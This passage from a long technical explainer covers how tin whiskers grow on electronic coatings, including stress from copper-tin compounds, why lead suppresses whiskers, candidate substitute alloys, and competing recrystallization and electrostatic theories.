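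Boettinger and colleagues proposed that a whisker starts at a small, near-surface grain with sloping sides underneath. Tin atoms arrive along the vertical boundaries, settle on the sloping faces, and lift the grain. The Brown group uses the broader term "weak grain" for any grain that gives way at a lower stress than its neighbors. A grain might be weak because it has a sloping boundary or because its crystal lattice lies at an angle that makes it softer. In the second case, the grain itself would deform and squeeze outward. Either way, the pressure around the weak grain stays lower than elsewhere, so tin keeps flowing toward it. When Jadhav and colleagues added weak grains with a fifth of the normal strength to their model, the simulated whiskers grew at about the measured rates.

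Whisker growth may depend more on differences in pressure within the coating than on the pressure itself. Jagtap, Sethuraman and Kumar (2020), in *Critical Evaluation of Relative Importance of Stress and Stress Gradient*, plated 4 micrometers of tin onto brass, an alloy of copper and zinc. The average stress leveled off over about 400 hours near 12 MPa of compression, the same figure as in the Brown simulation. But X-ray measurements showed that roughly the top 0.8 micrometers moved steadily toward tension. The deeper tin was therefore under more pressure than the tin near the surface, and this difference would drive atoms upward. The first whiskers appeared after about seven days, well before the average stress had stopped rising, so growth does not require a steady stress.

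Tin can travel a long way to a whisker. Chason and colleagues described a sample in which copper covered only half of a tin layer, so compound formed on one side of a sharp edge. After 26 days, whiskers had grown on the bare side as far as 700 micrometers from the edge, where the researchers found no compound. Moving tin atoms must have spread the stress along the coating over a distance hundreds of times its thickness, so an inspector who finds a whisker cannot assume that its cause is directly underneath.

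The Brown group also filmed the process in an electron microscope. In *Real-time SEM/FIB Studies of Whisker Growth and Surface Modification*, Jadhav, Buchovecky and colleagues show one grain that looked like its neighbors for 14 hours. The oxide around its edge then cracked, and within about 40 minutes the crack had encircled the grain. The grain rose as a whisker and grew about 14 micrometers in the next 34 hours.

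Where a whisker starts evidently depends more on the grain under the oxide than on the oxide itself, even though the oxide has to crack. The researchers tested whether weak spots in the oxide mattered by cutting small holes in it, half a micrometer to 5 micrometers across. Nothing grew from the holes, but more than five days later a hillock had come up through intact oxide about 10 micrometers from one of them. This makes it hard to find future whisker sites by inspection, because the grains that will rise look like all the others.

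A rising grain widens into a hillock if its boundary can move sideways and absorb neighboring grains. When the boundary stays in place, all the arriving tin goes into a narrow column, forming a whisker. In NIST's pure tin coatings, the boundaries moved freely, and hillocks about 20 micrometers across formed within days. When the team added copper to the plating bath, tiny particles of a compound formed throughout the tin and held the boundaries in place. Those coatings grew whiskers 200 micrometers long, as well as larger, twisted hillocks.

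### Other sources of stress

Several things besides the reaction with copper can compress a tin coating. JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, lists four causes in its account of whisker growth: stress left by plating, the copper-tin compound, oxidation and mechanical compression. Changes in temperature are a fifth. These causes differ mainly in how long they last.

Plating alone can compress the tin before the reaction adds much stress. Boettinger and colleagues measured 15.5 MPa of compression in a 16-micrometer coating of pure tin about 15 minutes after plating, when less than 20 nanometers of compound could have formed. Adding copper to the bath raised the compression to 36.5 MPa. They attributed the increase to the particles of compound, which make the surrounding tin expand by about 2% as they form. Over the following weeks, the layer of compound at the bottom of the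 coating added about as much stress as plating had. The Brown coatings, by contrast, were in tension after plating. Finishes of the same metal and thickness from two suppliers can therefore start out differently, one in compression and the other in tension.

Heating compresses the tin when the metal underneath expands less than tin does. Some component legs are made of alloy 42, an iron-nickel alloy that expands very little, and tin on these legs grows more whiskers when the temperature rises and falls repeatedly. According to Jain and colleagues, creep and whisker growth relax the stress from a single warming in about 100 minutes. But the stress returns each time someone switches the equipment on and it warms up.

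Corrosion stresses the coating in much the same way as the reaction with copper, because tin oxide takes up more room than the tin it replaces. In dry air the oxide soon stops thickening, and the stress it causes fades. In damp or polluted air, corrosion can continue for months, often unevenly, putting some patches of the coating under far more pressure than others.

Mechanical force can be the most persistent source of stress, because a screw, clamp or connector spring may press on a tin surface for the life of the product. Manufacturers also bend component legs to shape after plating. Boettinger and colleagues note that melting or heat-treating a tin coating usually reduces whisker growth, but that bending the legs afterward can bring back the compressive stress. But bending does not always act through compression. Jagtap, Sethuraman and Kumar found more whiskers on the stretched side of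 bent strips.

### Turning growth on and off

Pressure is also the easiest source of stress to control, and it has given researchers the most direct test of whether stress drives whisker growth. R. M. Fisher, L. S. Darken and K. G. Carroll showed in 1954 that squeezing tin makes whiskers grow much faster. Later researchers lacked a way to hold the pressure steady while they watched.

For *Whisker growth under a controlled driving force* (2020), Jagtap, Jain and Chason built a clamp small enough to fit inside an electron microscope. They used tin with only 40 nanometers of copper beneath it, too little for the reaction alone to start whiskers, and pressed on part of the surface at 25 MPa. Small bumps soon appeared beside the pressed area and spread up to 200 micrometers from its edge. Only about a quarter became long whiskers, all within 30 micrometers of the edge. These grew steadily by 0.5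 to 1.5 micrometers a day, and then many stopped, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The whisker the group filmed in 2010 grew by about 10 micrometers a day, and both rates are within the range that Clemson University gives.

*Sn Whisker Growth During Mechanical Loading and Unloading* (Jagtap, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up experiment in which the group pressed on a coating at 28 MPa for 48 hours, released it for 24 hours, and then restored the same pressure. They tracked 26 whiskers near the pressed area. The whiskers grew steadily under pressure, stopped almost immediately when the researchers released it, and started again when it returned. Within 10 micrometers of the edge, the average growth rate was 3.2 cubic micrometers an hour before the break and 1.14 after it, partly because some whiskers stopped for good. Another 12 whiskers appeared after the pressure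 came back.

This is stronger evidence than the timing of events in the 2010 study because the researchers changed only the stress. It shows that compressive stress can drive whisker growth and, in these coatings, is necessary for it. It does not show where the stress in an ordinary finish comes from, because the researchers deliberately excluded the reaction with copper.

The pressure experiments also suggest that whiskers grow only above a minimum stress. Jain and colleagues estimated this minimum by comparing their model with the distance from the clamp at which whiskers stopped appearing. Their estimate was 17 MPa for a new whisker, rising to 22 MPa once the whisker is 19 micrometers long, perhaps because the grain becomes harder to slide past its neighbors. Such a rise would explain why many whiskers start growing and then stop. An earlier estimate of the minimum, from heated coatings,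 was 15 MPa.

However, whiskers grew on the coatings in the 2010 study and on brass when the average stress was only about 12 MPa, below all of the estimated thresholds. Differences between the coatings may partly explain this. Stress also varies from grain to grain, so a coating with a low average stress can still exceed the threshold in places.

A larger mismatch is that some parts grow their first whisker after years in storage, while the model by Jain and colleagues, taken literally, implies that the reaction with copper stops producing whiskers within a month. For a coating 4 micrometers thick, they calculated that no whiskers grow if the compound thickens by less than about 0.56 nanometers an hour, because creep then keeps the stress below the threshold. According to the square-root equation, the compound's growth slows to that rate between six days and three weeks after plating. Jain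 and colleagues caution that their model describes an average whisker, whereas the exceptional ones do the damage. Later stress from handling, temperature changes or corrosion could also start whiskers on a coating that had seemed stable.

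## How does a little lead prevent whiskers?

Lead probably prevents whiskers mainly by changing the shape of the tin grains, so that the whole coating relieves its stress evenly instead of at a few weak grains. That explanation fits coatings with about 3% lead or more, but not an experiment in which 1% lead stopped whiskers for a year without changing the grain shape. Some researchers think that lead works mainly by making the copper-tin compound grow more evenly.

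Engineers relied on lead to prevent whiskers long before they could explain how it worked. The experiments behind the current explanations date from about 2005, some 46 years after Arnold's first paper on lead and shortly before the industry stopped using it. The summary of a project on lead substitutes, which ended in 2013 at the US Defense Department's environmental research programs (SERDP-ESTCP), still describes lead's mechanism as "not fully understood".

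### Tin, tin-copper and tin-lead compared

The NIST experiment compared coatings of pure tin, tin with about 3% copper, and tin with about 2% lead on bronze strips. The lead figure is approximate because different methods of analysis gave values from 1.0 to 3.5%. Within two days, whiskers had begun to grow on the tin-copper and hillocks on the pure tin. After 85 days, the 16-micrometer tin-lead coating still had neither.

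The pure tin probably resisted whiskers better than most commercial tin would have. Boettinger and colleagues had earlier found that bright tin grew no whiskers if they made the plating bath with very pure water, and that adding copper to the bath brought the whiskers back.

Lead lowered the stress from the start. About 15 minutes after plating, the compressive stress in the 16-micrometer tin-lead coating was 4.0 MPa, roughly a quarter of that in pure tin. Plating traps more lead in the tin than can stay dissolved, and the excess soon separates into particles about 10 nanometers across. This shrinks the alloy by about 0.13%, which relieves some of the compression. The calculated effect is more than twice the measured one, so the shrinkage explains the direction of the change but not its size.

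Lead did not stop the reaction with copper. After a year, the compound layer under the tin-lead was about as thick as under the other two coatings, so the tin-lead must have relieved the stress in some other way.

The NIST team attributed lead's effect to grain shape. A columnar coating has few sloping or horizontal boundaries where tin atoms can settle, but in an equiaxed coating almost every grain has one nearby. Atoms settle on all of these boundaries and lift the grains above them slightly, so the coating thickens evenly and no single grain protrudes.

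The thickening is far too small to see. The stiffness of tin squeezed in two directions is about 78 gigapascals, so relieving 12 MPa in a coating 5 micrometers thick requires it to thicken by

2 × (12 MPa / 78,000 MPa) × 5 micrometers ≈ 1.5 nanometers

The factor of two arises because the tin yields in two directions along the surface but can expand in only one, upward. The reaction keeps rebuilding the stress, so the coating must keep thickening, but it can do so without growing anything that could reach another conductor.

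Measurements of how the strips unbent over time supported this account. At the same stress, the tin-lead crept faster than pure tin, and pure tin crept faster than tin-copper. Yet a hardness test gave the same estimated strength, 44 MPa, for the tin-lead and the pure tin. Lead at this concentration evidently sped up slow deformation without making the metal softer in general, as one would expect if it gave the atoms more places to go.

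Lead changes the grains while the coating is still forming. In pure tin, each new layer of atoms continues the grain below it, so the grain grows into a pillar. NIST's *Lead-Free Surface Finishes for Electronic Components*, a project summary, describes how a second metal can interrupt this growth by collecting on the surface, which stops the grain underneath and forces the tin to start a new one. Lead collects on the surface naturally.

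### Testing the grain-shape explanation

The NIST coatings differed in starting stress, particles and grain shape, so the experiment could not show which difference mattered. In *Stress Relaxation in Sn-Based Films* (2011), Jadhav, Wasserman and colleagues at Brown University plated films of tin and of tin with about 10% lead onto silicon, with no copper present, to avoid the reaction with copper. They let the samples rest for a day to remove the stress left by plating, then heated them to create new stress, since tin expands about seven times as much as silicon.

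When the temperature rose by 40 °C, the compression in a 7.5-micrometer tin-lead coating never exceeded 3 to 4 MPa, a quarter to a fifth of that in pure tin of the same thickness. Without creep, the stress would have reached nearly 60 MPa, judging by the tin's stiffness and the difference in expansion. Creep therefore relieved most of the stress in the pure tin and nearly all of it in the tin-lead. The stress initially rose at the same rate in both coatings, which means that lead had not noticeably changed the tin's stiffness or expansion.

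Another possible explanation was that lead weakened the surface oxide, which would let tin atoms escape upward and relieve the stress, whatever the shape of the grains.

To test this, the researchers made coatings in two layers. One had 7.5 micrometers of pure tin under 1 micrometer of tin-lead, which gave it a tin-lead surface over columnar grains. When heated, it behaved almost exactly like pure tin. The other had 7.5 micrometers of tin-lead under 1 micrometer of pure tin, and it built up very little stress, as tin-lead does. The thick lower layer determined the result in both cases, so lead must act inside the coating.

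A thin coating gave even better evidence for the role of grain shape. A tin-lead film only 1 micrometer thick, deposited on silicon, relieved little of its stress and behaved much like a pure tin film of that thickness. It contained the same proportion of lead as the thick coating, but its grains were columnar and ran from top to bottom. In earlier work, the group had seen a 1.45-micrometer tin-lead film on copper relieve its stress well, and they found equiaxed grains when they cut through a similar film. Lead did not help without the right grain shape, although Jadhav and colleagues did not establish why columnar grains grew in the film on silicon but not in the one on copper.

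Grain size cannot explain these results. Among the pure tin films, the thicker ones had larger grains and relieved stress faster. Lead makes the grains smaller, which should slow stress relief, yet the thick tin-lead coating relieved stress fastest.

The experiment measured stress, not whiskers. It shows how lead could remove the force that drives whiskers, and the group points out that the conditions that relieved stress well on silicon also produce fewer whiskers over copper. The experiment does not show whether lead has other effects that matter when copper is present.

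### Does lead make the compound grow more evenly?

Copper can enter a tin coating through the grains or along the boundaries between them. If most of it travels along the boundaries, the copper-tin compound grows upward there in wedges that push the grains apart. Zhang and Schwager (2006), in *Effects of lead on tin whisker elimination efforts toward lead-free and whisker-free*, concluded that lead makes more of the copper travel through the grains, so the compound forms an even layer and the coating becomes less compressed as the layer grows. They measured the stress in a coating with 40% lead, far more than is needed to prevent whiskers. They thought equiaxed grains might also help, but only as a secondary factor.

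The best evidence for this view comes from coatings with much less lead. In *Least lead addition to mitigate tin whisker for ambient storage* (2013), Kim, Suganuma and colleagues plated copper with 5 micrometers of matte tin containing between 0 and 10% lead and kept the samples at room temperature for a year. Whiskers appeared on the pure tin within a day and grew up to 52 micrometers long. None grew on the coatings with lead, even at 1%. But the grains changed from columnar to equiaxed only at 3% lead or more, so grain shape cannot explain why 1% was enough.

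Kim and colleagues proposed that small grains of lead sit in the boundaries between the tin grains and block the compound from growing there. This would reduce the stress and leave the boundaries free to move, so that a rising grain could widen into a hillock instead of growing into a whisker. The lead-bearing coatings did grow hillocks. The explanation also agrees with the NIST finding that particles of compound hold boundaries in place and favor whiskers.

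The two groups disagree about whether compound forms along the grain boundaries of pure tin. In Osaka, Kim and colleagues found it there after a year. Boettinger and colleagues at NIST saw none, and argued that copper arriving from below should not form separate particles there once a continuous layer covers the copper. The Osaka coatings were matte and 5 micrometers thick, while those the NIST team cut open were bright and 16 micrometers thick, which may explain some of the difference. Researchers also disagree about whether lead reduces the amount of compound. Kim and colleagues saw less of it with lead, but the Brown group had found that lead reduced the stress without much changing how fast the compound formed.

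The simplest way to reconcile the experiments is that lead both makes the layer of compound more even and changes the shape of the grains. The effect on the compound would matter most when there is too little lead to change the grains. Lead reduced the stress even on silicon, where no compound could form, so an even layer cannot be the whole explanation. Nor can grain shape, unless the result with 1% lead is wrong.

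Wang, Ashworth and Wilcox (2014), in *An Investigation Into the Role of Lead as a Suppressant for Tin*, also argued for several causes. As they raised the lead content toward 10%, the grains became more equiaxed and the compound changed from separate wedges to an even layer. Because both changes happened together, comparing coatings with different amounts of lead cannot easily separate their effects. They suggested as a third cause that soft, lead-rich particles throughout the coating absorb some of the strain. The thin film on silicon counts against this as a major cause, since it had plenty of lead and still relieved little stress. They also found no lead in the surface oxide of a coating with 10% lead after 270 days, which fits the Brown group's conclusion that lead does not act at the surface.

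### Where the protection fails

Thin coatings with little lead can still grow whiskers. When Boettinger and colleagues re-examined their samples after 2.5 years, the 7- and 16-micrometer coatings had not changed, but the 3-micrometer tin-lead had a few whiskers about 20 micrometers long, and the 3-micrometer pure tin had a few longer ones. The team suspected that too much handling had damaged the thin coatings. But many real finishes are about that thin, and people handle components too.

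Those coatings contained about 2% lead, less than the engineers' 3% rule calls for. But Wang and colleagues saw whiskers on brass with coatings that contained up to 5% lead, and the lead had moved after plating and gathered around the whiskers. Brass contains zinc as well as copper, so it may have put the coating under a kind of stress that the usual tests on copper do not produce.

A very small amount of lead may even increase the number of whiskers. In the SERDP-ESTCP project, tin with 1 to 3% lead had more whiskers than pure tin, but the researchers had plated the pure tin by a method known to produce few. Hillman and colleagues found slightly fewer whiskers on pure tin than on tin with 1% lead at most of their inspections. They suggested that a trace of lead might add stress to the coating. But they stopped counting at ten whiskers per area, which could have hidden how many grew on the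 worst patches of pure tin.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Osaka study, in which samples with 1% lead grew no whiskers for a year, but the conditions were very different. Kim and colleagues stored flat samples at room temperature, while Hillman and colleagues bent their wires and kept them hot and humid. An equiaxed coating doesn't guarantee protection either. Boettinger and colleagues cite a 2002 study that found whiskers on matte tin and tin-copper whose grains were not columnar, and advise treating grain shape as only part of a strategy against whiskers.

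The uncertainty about small amounts of lead seldom mattered while lead was legal, because platers were already adding more than the rule required. Smetana, Lau and colleagues report in *iNEMI Recommendations on Lead Free Finishes for Components Used in High-Reliability Products* (2006) that the usual finish on the metal legs of chips contained 7 to 37% lead, at least twice the required amount. Platers added that much mostly to help with soldering.

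### Why no other element has replaced lead

A substitute for lead has to suppress whiskers, solder well, and be practical to plate on billions of parts. Several elements meet one or two of these conditions.

Copper is already in the common lead-free solder, so using it in the finish as well would have been convenient, but it makes whiskers worse. In *The Formation of Whiskers on Electroplated Tin Containing Copper*, NIST researchers found that whiskers grew even though copper reduced the grain size by about two-thirds, so smaller grains alone are not enough to prevent them.

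The SERDP-ESTCP project tested tin with copper and five other elements added, at 1 to 3% each. After 8,000 hours of aging, tin with gold, germanium or antimony had far fewer whiskers than pure tin, while nickel and cobalt made whisker growth much worse. The gold and germanium coatings developed tiny pores as particles fell out of the surface, and the antimony coating was very porous, so it is unclear whether the elements themselves or the pores suppressed the whiskers.

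Bismuth is the most promising candidate because it behaves most like lead. Snipes, Flowers and colleagues (2015) chose it for *Influence on Sn whiskering of controlled bismuth additions to sputtered Sn films* because it barely dissolves in solid tin and forms no compounds with it. NIST researchers produced equiaxed grains by adding 3% bismuth by atom count and switching the plating current on and off. Whenever the current stopped, bismuth from the bath replaced some of the tin on the surface, and new grains had to form when the current resumed.

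The Osaka group then tried smaller amounts of bismuth, plated with a steady current. In *Mitigation of Sn Whisker Growth by Small Bi Additions*, Jo, Nagao and colleagues tested tin with 0.5, 1 and 2% bismuth in four ways: a year at room temperature, 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity, three days under a loaded ball, and 100 cycles between −20 and 80 °C. Pure tin grew whiskers in every test, including one about 35 micrometers long beside the ball. The bismuth coatings grew no whiskers, though bumps less than 5 micrometers high formed in the last two tests. Even 0.5% bismuth made the grains equiaxed, which 1% lead did not.

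Bismuth causes the most difficulty when used with tin-lead solder. One mixture of tin, lead and bismuth melts at 96 °C, a temperature some equipment can reach in use. Smetana and colleagues explain that a finish with only 1 to 5% bismuth cannot form this mixture but can form another that melts at 135 °C, still well below the melting point of ordinary tin-lead solder. For use with tin-lead, they advised 3 to 5% bismuth, which is enough to suppress whiskers but too little to form the lowest-melting mixture. Too much bismuth also makes bent component legs harder to solder. Bismuth is therefore easiest to use with lead-free solder and awkward for the aerospace and military manufacturers who still use tin-lead and have the most to fear from whiskers.

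Smetana and colleagues wrote for a group of eleven large electronics companies, which also stated what they would accept from suppliers. For parts with copper legs, the answers were:

| Finish | Accept without a whisker test | Accept if it passes a test | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin with 1.5–4% silver | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Tin with 2–4% bismuth | 9% | 64% | 27% |
| Matte tin | 0% | 36% | 64% |
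| Tin-copper | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| Bright tin | 0% | 9% | 91% |

Silver did best, although the group had seen only limited tests of it and was asking for more. Some companies restricted bismuth for reasons unrelated to whiskers. All the companies accepted nickel-palladium-gold, which avoids the problem because it contains no tin, but only about a tenth of chip legs had it at the time.

A short track record is another obstacle for any new alloy. Lead had been used for decades by 2006, whereas the bismuth results cover a year at most. After that year, Jo and colleagues noticed that the equiaxed grains in their bismuth coatings seemed to be turning columnar as they grew. If grain shape prevents whiskers, the protection could weaken with age, which only longer tests would show.

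Most component makers switched to pure tin without waiting for such tests. It was the cheapest and most convenient way to remove lead, and they could reduce whiskers in other ways, such as plating a layer of nickel underneath. Lal and Moyer observed in *Tin-Bismuth Finishes and the Phenomenon of Whiskers* (2005) that the industry had not adopted any one lead-free alloy for every use.

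## Why do researchers still disagree about the cause?

Researchers agree that a tin whisker grows from its base, that tin reaches it from far across the coating, and that squeezing the coating can speed its growth. They disagree about whether whiskers always need compressive stress to grow, why one grain among thousands grows into a whisker, and whether an electric field at the surface could drive the growth instead. The stress explanation has by far the best experimental support, but researchers cannot yet use it to predict which coatings will grow long whiskers, and several experiments seem to contradict parts of it.

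### What a complete theory would predict

With a complete theory, an engineer could measure a fresh coating and predict where and when whiskers will appear, how fast they will grow and how long they will get.

The stress theory is strongest in explaining how fast whiskers grow, since Brown University's simulated whiskers grew at about the measured rates. It explains timing less well, because the Brown model does not account for parts that grow their first whisker after years.

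Explaining where whiskers grow is harder still, because they are so rare. Borra, Georgiev and colleagues (2017), in *Microscopic structure of metal whiskers*, put the number at between one per 1,000 grains and one per 100,000. In a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Effects of local film properties on the nucleation and growth*, the grains that became whiskers or hillocks had lattices at a markedly different angle from their neighbors'. Before growth, they were also under more strain perpendicular to the surface, and this strain had relaxed after growth. The thesis concludes that these properties determined "at least in part" which grains grew.

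Researchers can describe the distribution of whisker lengths well but have no accepted explanation for it. The lengths roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Most whiskers are short, and a few are many times longer than the rest. If the median length on a coating were 20 micrometers and one standard deviation corresponded to a factor of three, about one whisker in 6 would be longer than 60 micrometers, one in 44 longer than 180, and one in 740 longer than 540. A model of the average whisker is of little use for understanding the one in 740, which is the most likely to reach another conductor. Thickness also follows a log-normal distribution, but Borra and colleagues report no correlation between thickness and length.

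### Whiskers without the expected causes

Rodekohr (2008) concluded in a doctoral thesis at Auburn University, *Material Factors Influencing Metallic Whisker Growth*, that neither the copper-tin compound nor the surface oxide is necessary for whiskers to grow. Both play a part in the usual account, in which the compound squeezes the coating and the oxide holds it down.

NIST researchers had reached similar results. *Whisker/Hillock Formation on As-electrodeposited and Indentation Stressed Sn Film* (Moon, Boettinger and colleagues, 2008) describes a tin-copper coating on tungsten that grew whiskers with no tin-copper compound at the boundary between the coating and the tungsten. But the coating contained copper, so particles of the compound could still compress the tin from within. The experiment therefore shows only that whiskers do not need a layer of the compound beneath the coating. Researchers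 who attribute whiskers to stress can also point to sources of stress that do not require copper.

The evidence on oxide is harder to reconcile. The NIST team found whiskers on tin after nine days in a vacuum of 2 × 10⁻⁹ pascals, about one fifty-trillionth of atmospheric pressure, where very little oxide can form. Gold also grows whiskers, although it does not oxidize in air. Yet the Brown group saw the stress in tin fall at once when they stripped off the oxide. The surface layer may mainly affect the shape of what grows. When Moon and colleagues pressed on tin, the surface they had milled with an ion beam grew more hillocks, while the untouched surface grew more whiskers. But that effect would not explain how a coating without oxide stays under stress long enough to grow anything.

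Rodekohr found that whiskers grew on films in tension as well as on films in compression, which is his most difficult finding for the stress account to explain. Applying an outside force increased growth whether it squeezed or stretched the film. The standard reply is that these are average stresses. Tin crystals are stiffer in some directions than others, so a film stretched overall can contain grains under compression. This is plausible, and X-ray measurements on brass have shown that stress varies with depth inside a single coating. But this reply also makes the stress account harder to refute, because if every whisker on a stretched film counts as a sign of hidden compression, only measurements of individual grains can test the idea.

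More compression does not always produce more growth. Moon and colleagues plated pure tin at currents from 30 to 200 milliamperes per square centimeter. Higher currents left the tin under more compression, but the hillocks became fewer and then disappeared. The higher currents also changed the shape and orientation of the grains. The team suggested that under high stress, layers of atoms may slip past one another and relieve the stress before slow creep can build a hillock.

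Rodekohr found that smoother base surfaces promoted whiskers, and concluded that whiskers probably grow by several mechanisms, depending on the coating and the metal beneath it. If so, some experimental results that seem contradictory may come from different processes.

### Creep and sliding grains

Researchers who accept that stress drives whisker growth still have to explain how the tin moves and how a grain rises out of the surface. The NIST explanation is localized creep, in which atoms collect beneath one grain and lift it. Atoms in a stressed metal can drift through the grains (Nabarro-Herring creep) or along the boundaries between them (Coble creep). Room temperature is about 60% of tin's melting point, measured from absolute zero. Copper would have to be at 542 °C to reach the same fraction of its melting point. Under these conditions, Moon and colleagues expected mostly Coble creep.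 If more atoms settle on one side of a whisker's base than on the other, the whisker curves.

The rising grain must also slide past its neighbors. In 2008, the NIST team's list of unanswered questions included what role this sliding plays, what first concentrates the flow at one grain, and why whiskers kink.

They also looked for the minimum stress needed to grow whiskers by pressing a sapphire ball half a millimeter across into 15 micrometers of tin on a copper plate. Whiskers grew around the dent. Based on a preliminary computer model, they appeared to need more than 10 MPa of compression in one direction along the surface and more than 2 MPa in the other. The Brown group later estimated 17 MPa from its clamp experiments. Another Purdue thesis, *Microstructure evolution and surface defect formation in tin films*, proposes a different kind of threshold for coatings that are repeatedly heated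 and cooled, a critical stress above which whiskers become the main way the coating relieves its stress. Whiskers were not the main form of stress relief in Brown's unheated coatings.

### Recrystallization

In *Dynamic Recrystallization (DRX) as the Mechanism for Sn Whisker Development. Part I* (2009), Vianco and Rejent of Sandia National Laboratories argued that a whisker is a series of new grains rather than an existing grain that moves. They criticized the popular comparison of a whisker to toothpaste squeezed from a tube. Whiskers grow at stresses well below those at which tin yields, and only from certain grains. In the pressure experiments of the 1950s, higher stress made whiskers grow faster but not longer. They also photographed whiskers 10 to 25 micrometers thick on a coating whose grains were only 2 to 3 micrometers across, which suggests that several neighboring grains can grow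 together.

Deforming a metal creates dislocations, which are line-shaped faults in the crystal lattice that store energy. In recrystallization, new grains with few faults form and consume the damaged ones. The process is "dynamic" if the deformation continues while this happens. According to the Sandia account, a whisker grows in these steps:

1. Dislocations pile up at a grain boundary near the surface.
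2. A new grain forms there and consumes the old one.
3. The boundaries around it cannot move sideways, so the new grain grows out of the surface.
4. Tin continues to arrive and deformation continues to store energy, so the cycle repeats and the whisker lengthens.

With only one or two cycles, the result is a short stub. If the boundaries can move, it is a hillock.

Vianco and Neilsen (2015), in *Dynamic Recrystallization Model for Whisker and Hillock Growth*, turned this into a prediction. Recrystallization should begin when the permanent strain in the tin exceeds a critical value:

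ε_c = A D₀ᵐ Zⁿ, where Z = (strain rate) × exp(ΔH / RT)

D₀ is the initial grain size, T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and ΔH is the energy barrier to creep. A, m and n are material constants. Slow deformation and high temperature make Z small, which lowers the critical strain.

Researchers tested the model's prediction by depositing tin 0.25 to 4.9 micrometers thick on silicon, with no copper present, and keeping the samples at 35 to 150 °C for nine days. Whiskers and hillocks were common on films 0.5 and 1 micrometer thick and much less common on films of 2 micrometers or more, broadly as the model predicted. But the thinnest film, which should have grown the most, grew few. The model also used deformation data for tin-silver-copper solder because the data for pure tin were incomplete. The critical strain changed by a factor of nearly 10,000 between slow and fast deformation,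 so a small error in the strain rate could reverse a prediction.

The Sandia researchers have not always agreed about compression. The 2009 paper says whiskers need it, but in the 2015 model only the amount of stored energy matters, whether the tin is stretched or compressed. The later model would explain Rodekohr's whiskers on stretched films. As evidence, Vianco and Neilsen report that it made no difference whether they stretched or compressed the tin by bending the samples with a 500-gram load. But the load produced only about a tenth as much strain as the heating, so the heating would have dominated either way.

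The recrystallization and creep explanations for whisker growth are easier to combine than they appear in the debate, because both require stress and a supply of tin from elsewhere in the coating. The difference between them is in what happens at the whisker's root, which researchers cannot see by filming the surface.

### An electric field at the surface

Victor Karpov, a physicist at the University of Toledo in Ohio, proposed a different driving force, the electric field at the metal's surface. Differences in grain orientation, contamination and oxide leave patches of positive and negative charge on the surface, each typically a few micrometers across. The field just above a patch could reach a million volts per centimeter. In *Electrostatic theory of metal whiskers*, Karpov (2014) argued that such a field makes it energetically favorable for the metal to form thin filaments.

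The field pushes opposite charges to the two ends of a filament, which lowers its energy. Making the filament also costs energy, because it adds new surface. The total change in energy is

F = πσdh − εE²h³ / (3Λ)

where h is the filament's length, d its diameter, σ the energy per unit area of new surface, E the electric field and ε the permittivity of the surroundings, which is about 1 for air in the units Karpov uses. Λ depends weakly on the filament's proportions and is roughly 1 to 3. Doubling the length doubles the cost but multiplies the gain by eight. A very short filament therefore tends to shrink, while one that passes a critical length keeps growing. Karpov puts the critical length at about 10 nanometers.

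Random thermal motion has to carry the filament past that length. The average wait is

τ = τ₀ exp(W / kT)

where W is the energy barrier, kT is the typical thermal energy and τ₀ is a very short time, between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Karpov estimated the barrier at 1 to 10 electronvolts. With the shortest value of τ₀, a barrier of 1 electronvolt takes about two hours to cross at room temperature. A barrier of 2 electronvolts would take longer than the age of the universe. Whiskers could therefore start only where the barrier is near the bottom of Karpov's range. This might explain why they are rare, but it also means that a modest change in a field nobody has measured could produce almost any waiting time.

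After it forms, a whisker should grow slowly for 8 to 28 hours, until it is about as long as the charged patch is wide, and then speed up to a steady rate. The predicted steady rate was about a hundred times too high, though a more accurate formula reduced it by at least a factor of ten. Growth stops where the tip reaches a region of weak field. These regions occur at random, so whisker lengths vary widely.

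The whisker lengths Karpov predicts come close to a log-normal distribution. But to match published data, Karpov had to set one unknown coefficient to between 0.1 and 0.2, after saying it should be close to 1. Even a good fit would not prove much, because log-normal distributions arise whenever many independent random factors multiply together.

The theory's biggest early weakness was that it predicted needles about a nanometer wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a typical whisker. Borra and colleagues, a Toledo team that included Karpov, acknowledged this and suggested that a whisker is a bundle of many filaments that grew side by side. They cut a slice of a whisker thin enough for an electron microscope and saw lines along its length, with a spacing similar to the coating's grain size of about 67 nanometers. They conceded that the cutting might have produced some of the fine structure.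 Other researchers have also reported whiskers that are not single crystals, contrary to the usual description.

### Testing the electrostatic theory

If Karpov is right, applying an electric field should make whiskers grow faster. Hilty, Corman and Herrmann had tested this at the connector maker Tyco Electronics nine years before his paper. In *Electrostatic fields and current-flow impact on whisker growth* (2005), they reported no significant effect from the fields and currents they used. Karpov later described preliminary results in SMT007 Magazine's *Electrostatic Mechanism of Nucleation and Growth of Metal Whiskers*. Whiskers grew within a week under 3,000 volts per centimeter, but the air was also very humid, and humidity can cause whiskers by corroding the tin.

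The Toledo group then used radiation, which charges the glass beneath a tin film and so creates an electric field without wires. Vasko (2015) reports in *Evidence of rapid tin whisker growth under electron irradiation* that tin films grew whiskers after exposure to the electron beam of a medical accelerator, while matching films kept out of the beam did not.

Oudat, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Gamma- and x-ray accelerated tin whisker development*, tried to separate the effect of charge from other effects of radiation. They deposited strips of tin 250 nanometers thick on glass with a conducting layer and placed a gamma-ray source over the middle. Whisker growth did not depend on distance from the source when the conducting layer connected the strips, but when the researchers cut the layer between them, the strips nearest the source grew more and longer whiskers. The theory predicts this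 because a connected layer lets charge spread out evenly. Direct damage to the tin is an unlikely explanation because an atom needs about 22 electronvolts to leave its place in the lattice, and the gamma rays could give it no more than 4.

The team calculated that whiskers formed about 55 times faster under gamma rays and 246 times faster under X-rays, but it counted only the hours of irradiation as exposure. The full gamma-ray dose took 60 to 120 hours, spread over about a month, so a factor of 55 would still correspond to a large effect at the end of the month, roughly 5 to 9 times as many whiskers.

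In a second test, Oudat and colleagues shielded half of a sample with lead and exposed the other half to X-rays. According to their theory, charge should have spread across the sample and produced similar numbers of whiskers on both halves, but the numbers differed. They suggested that radiation might have freed extra charges or caused some structural damage after all.

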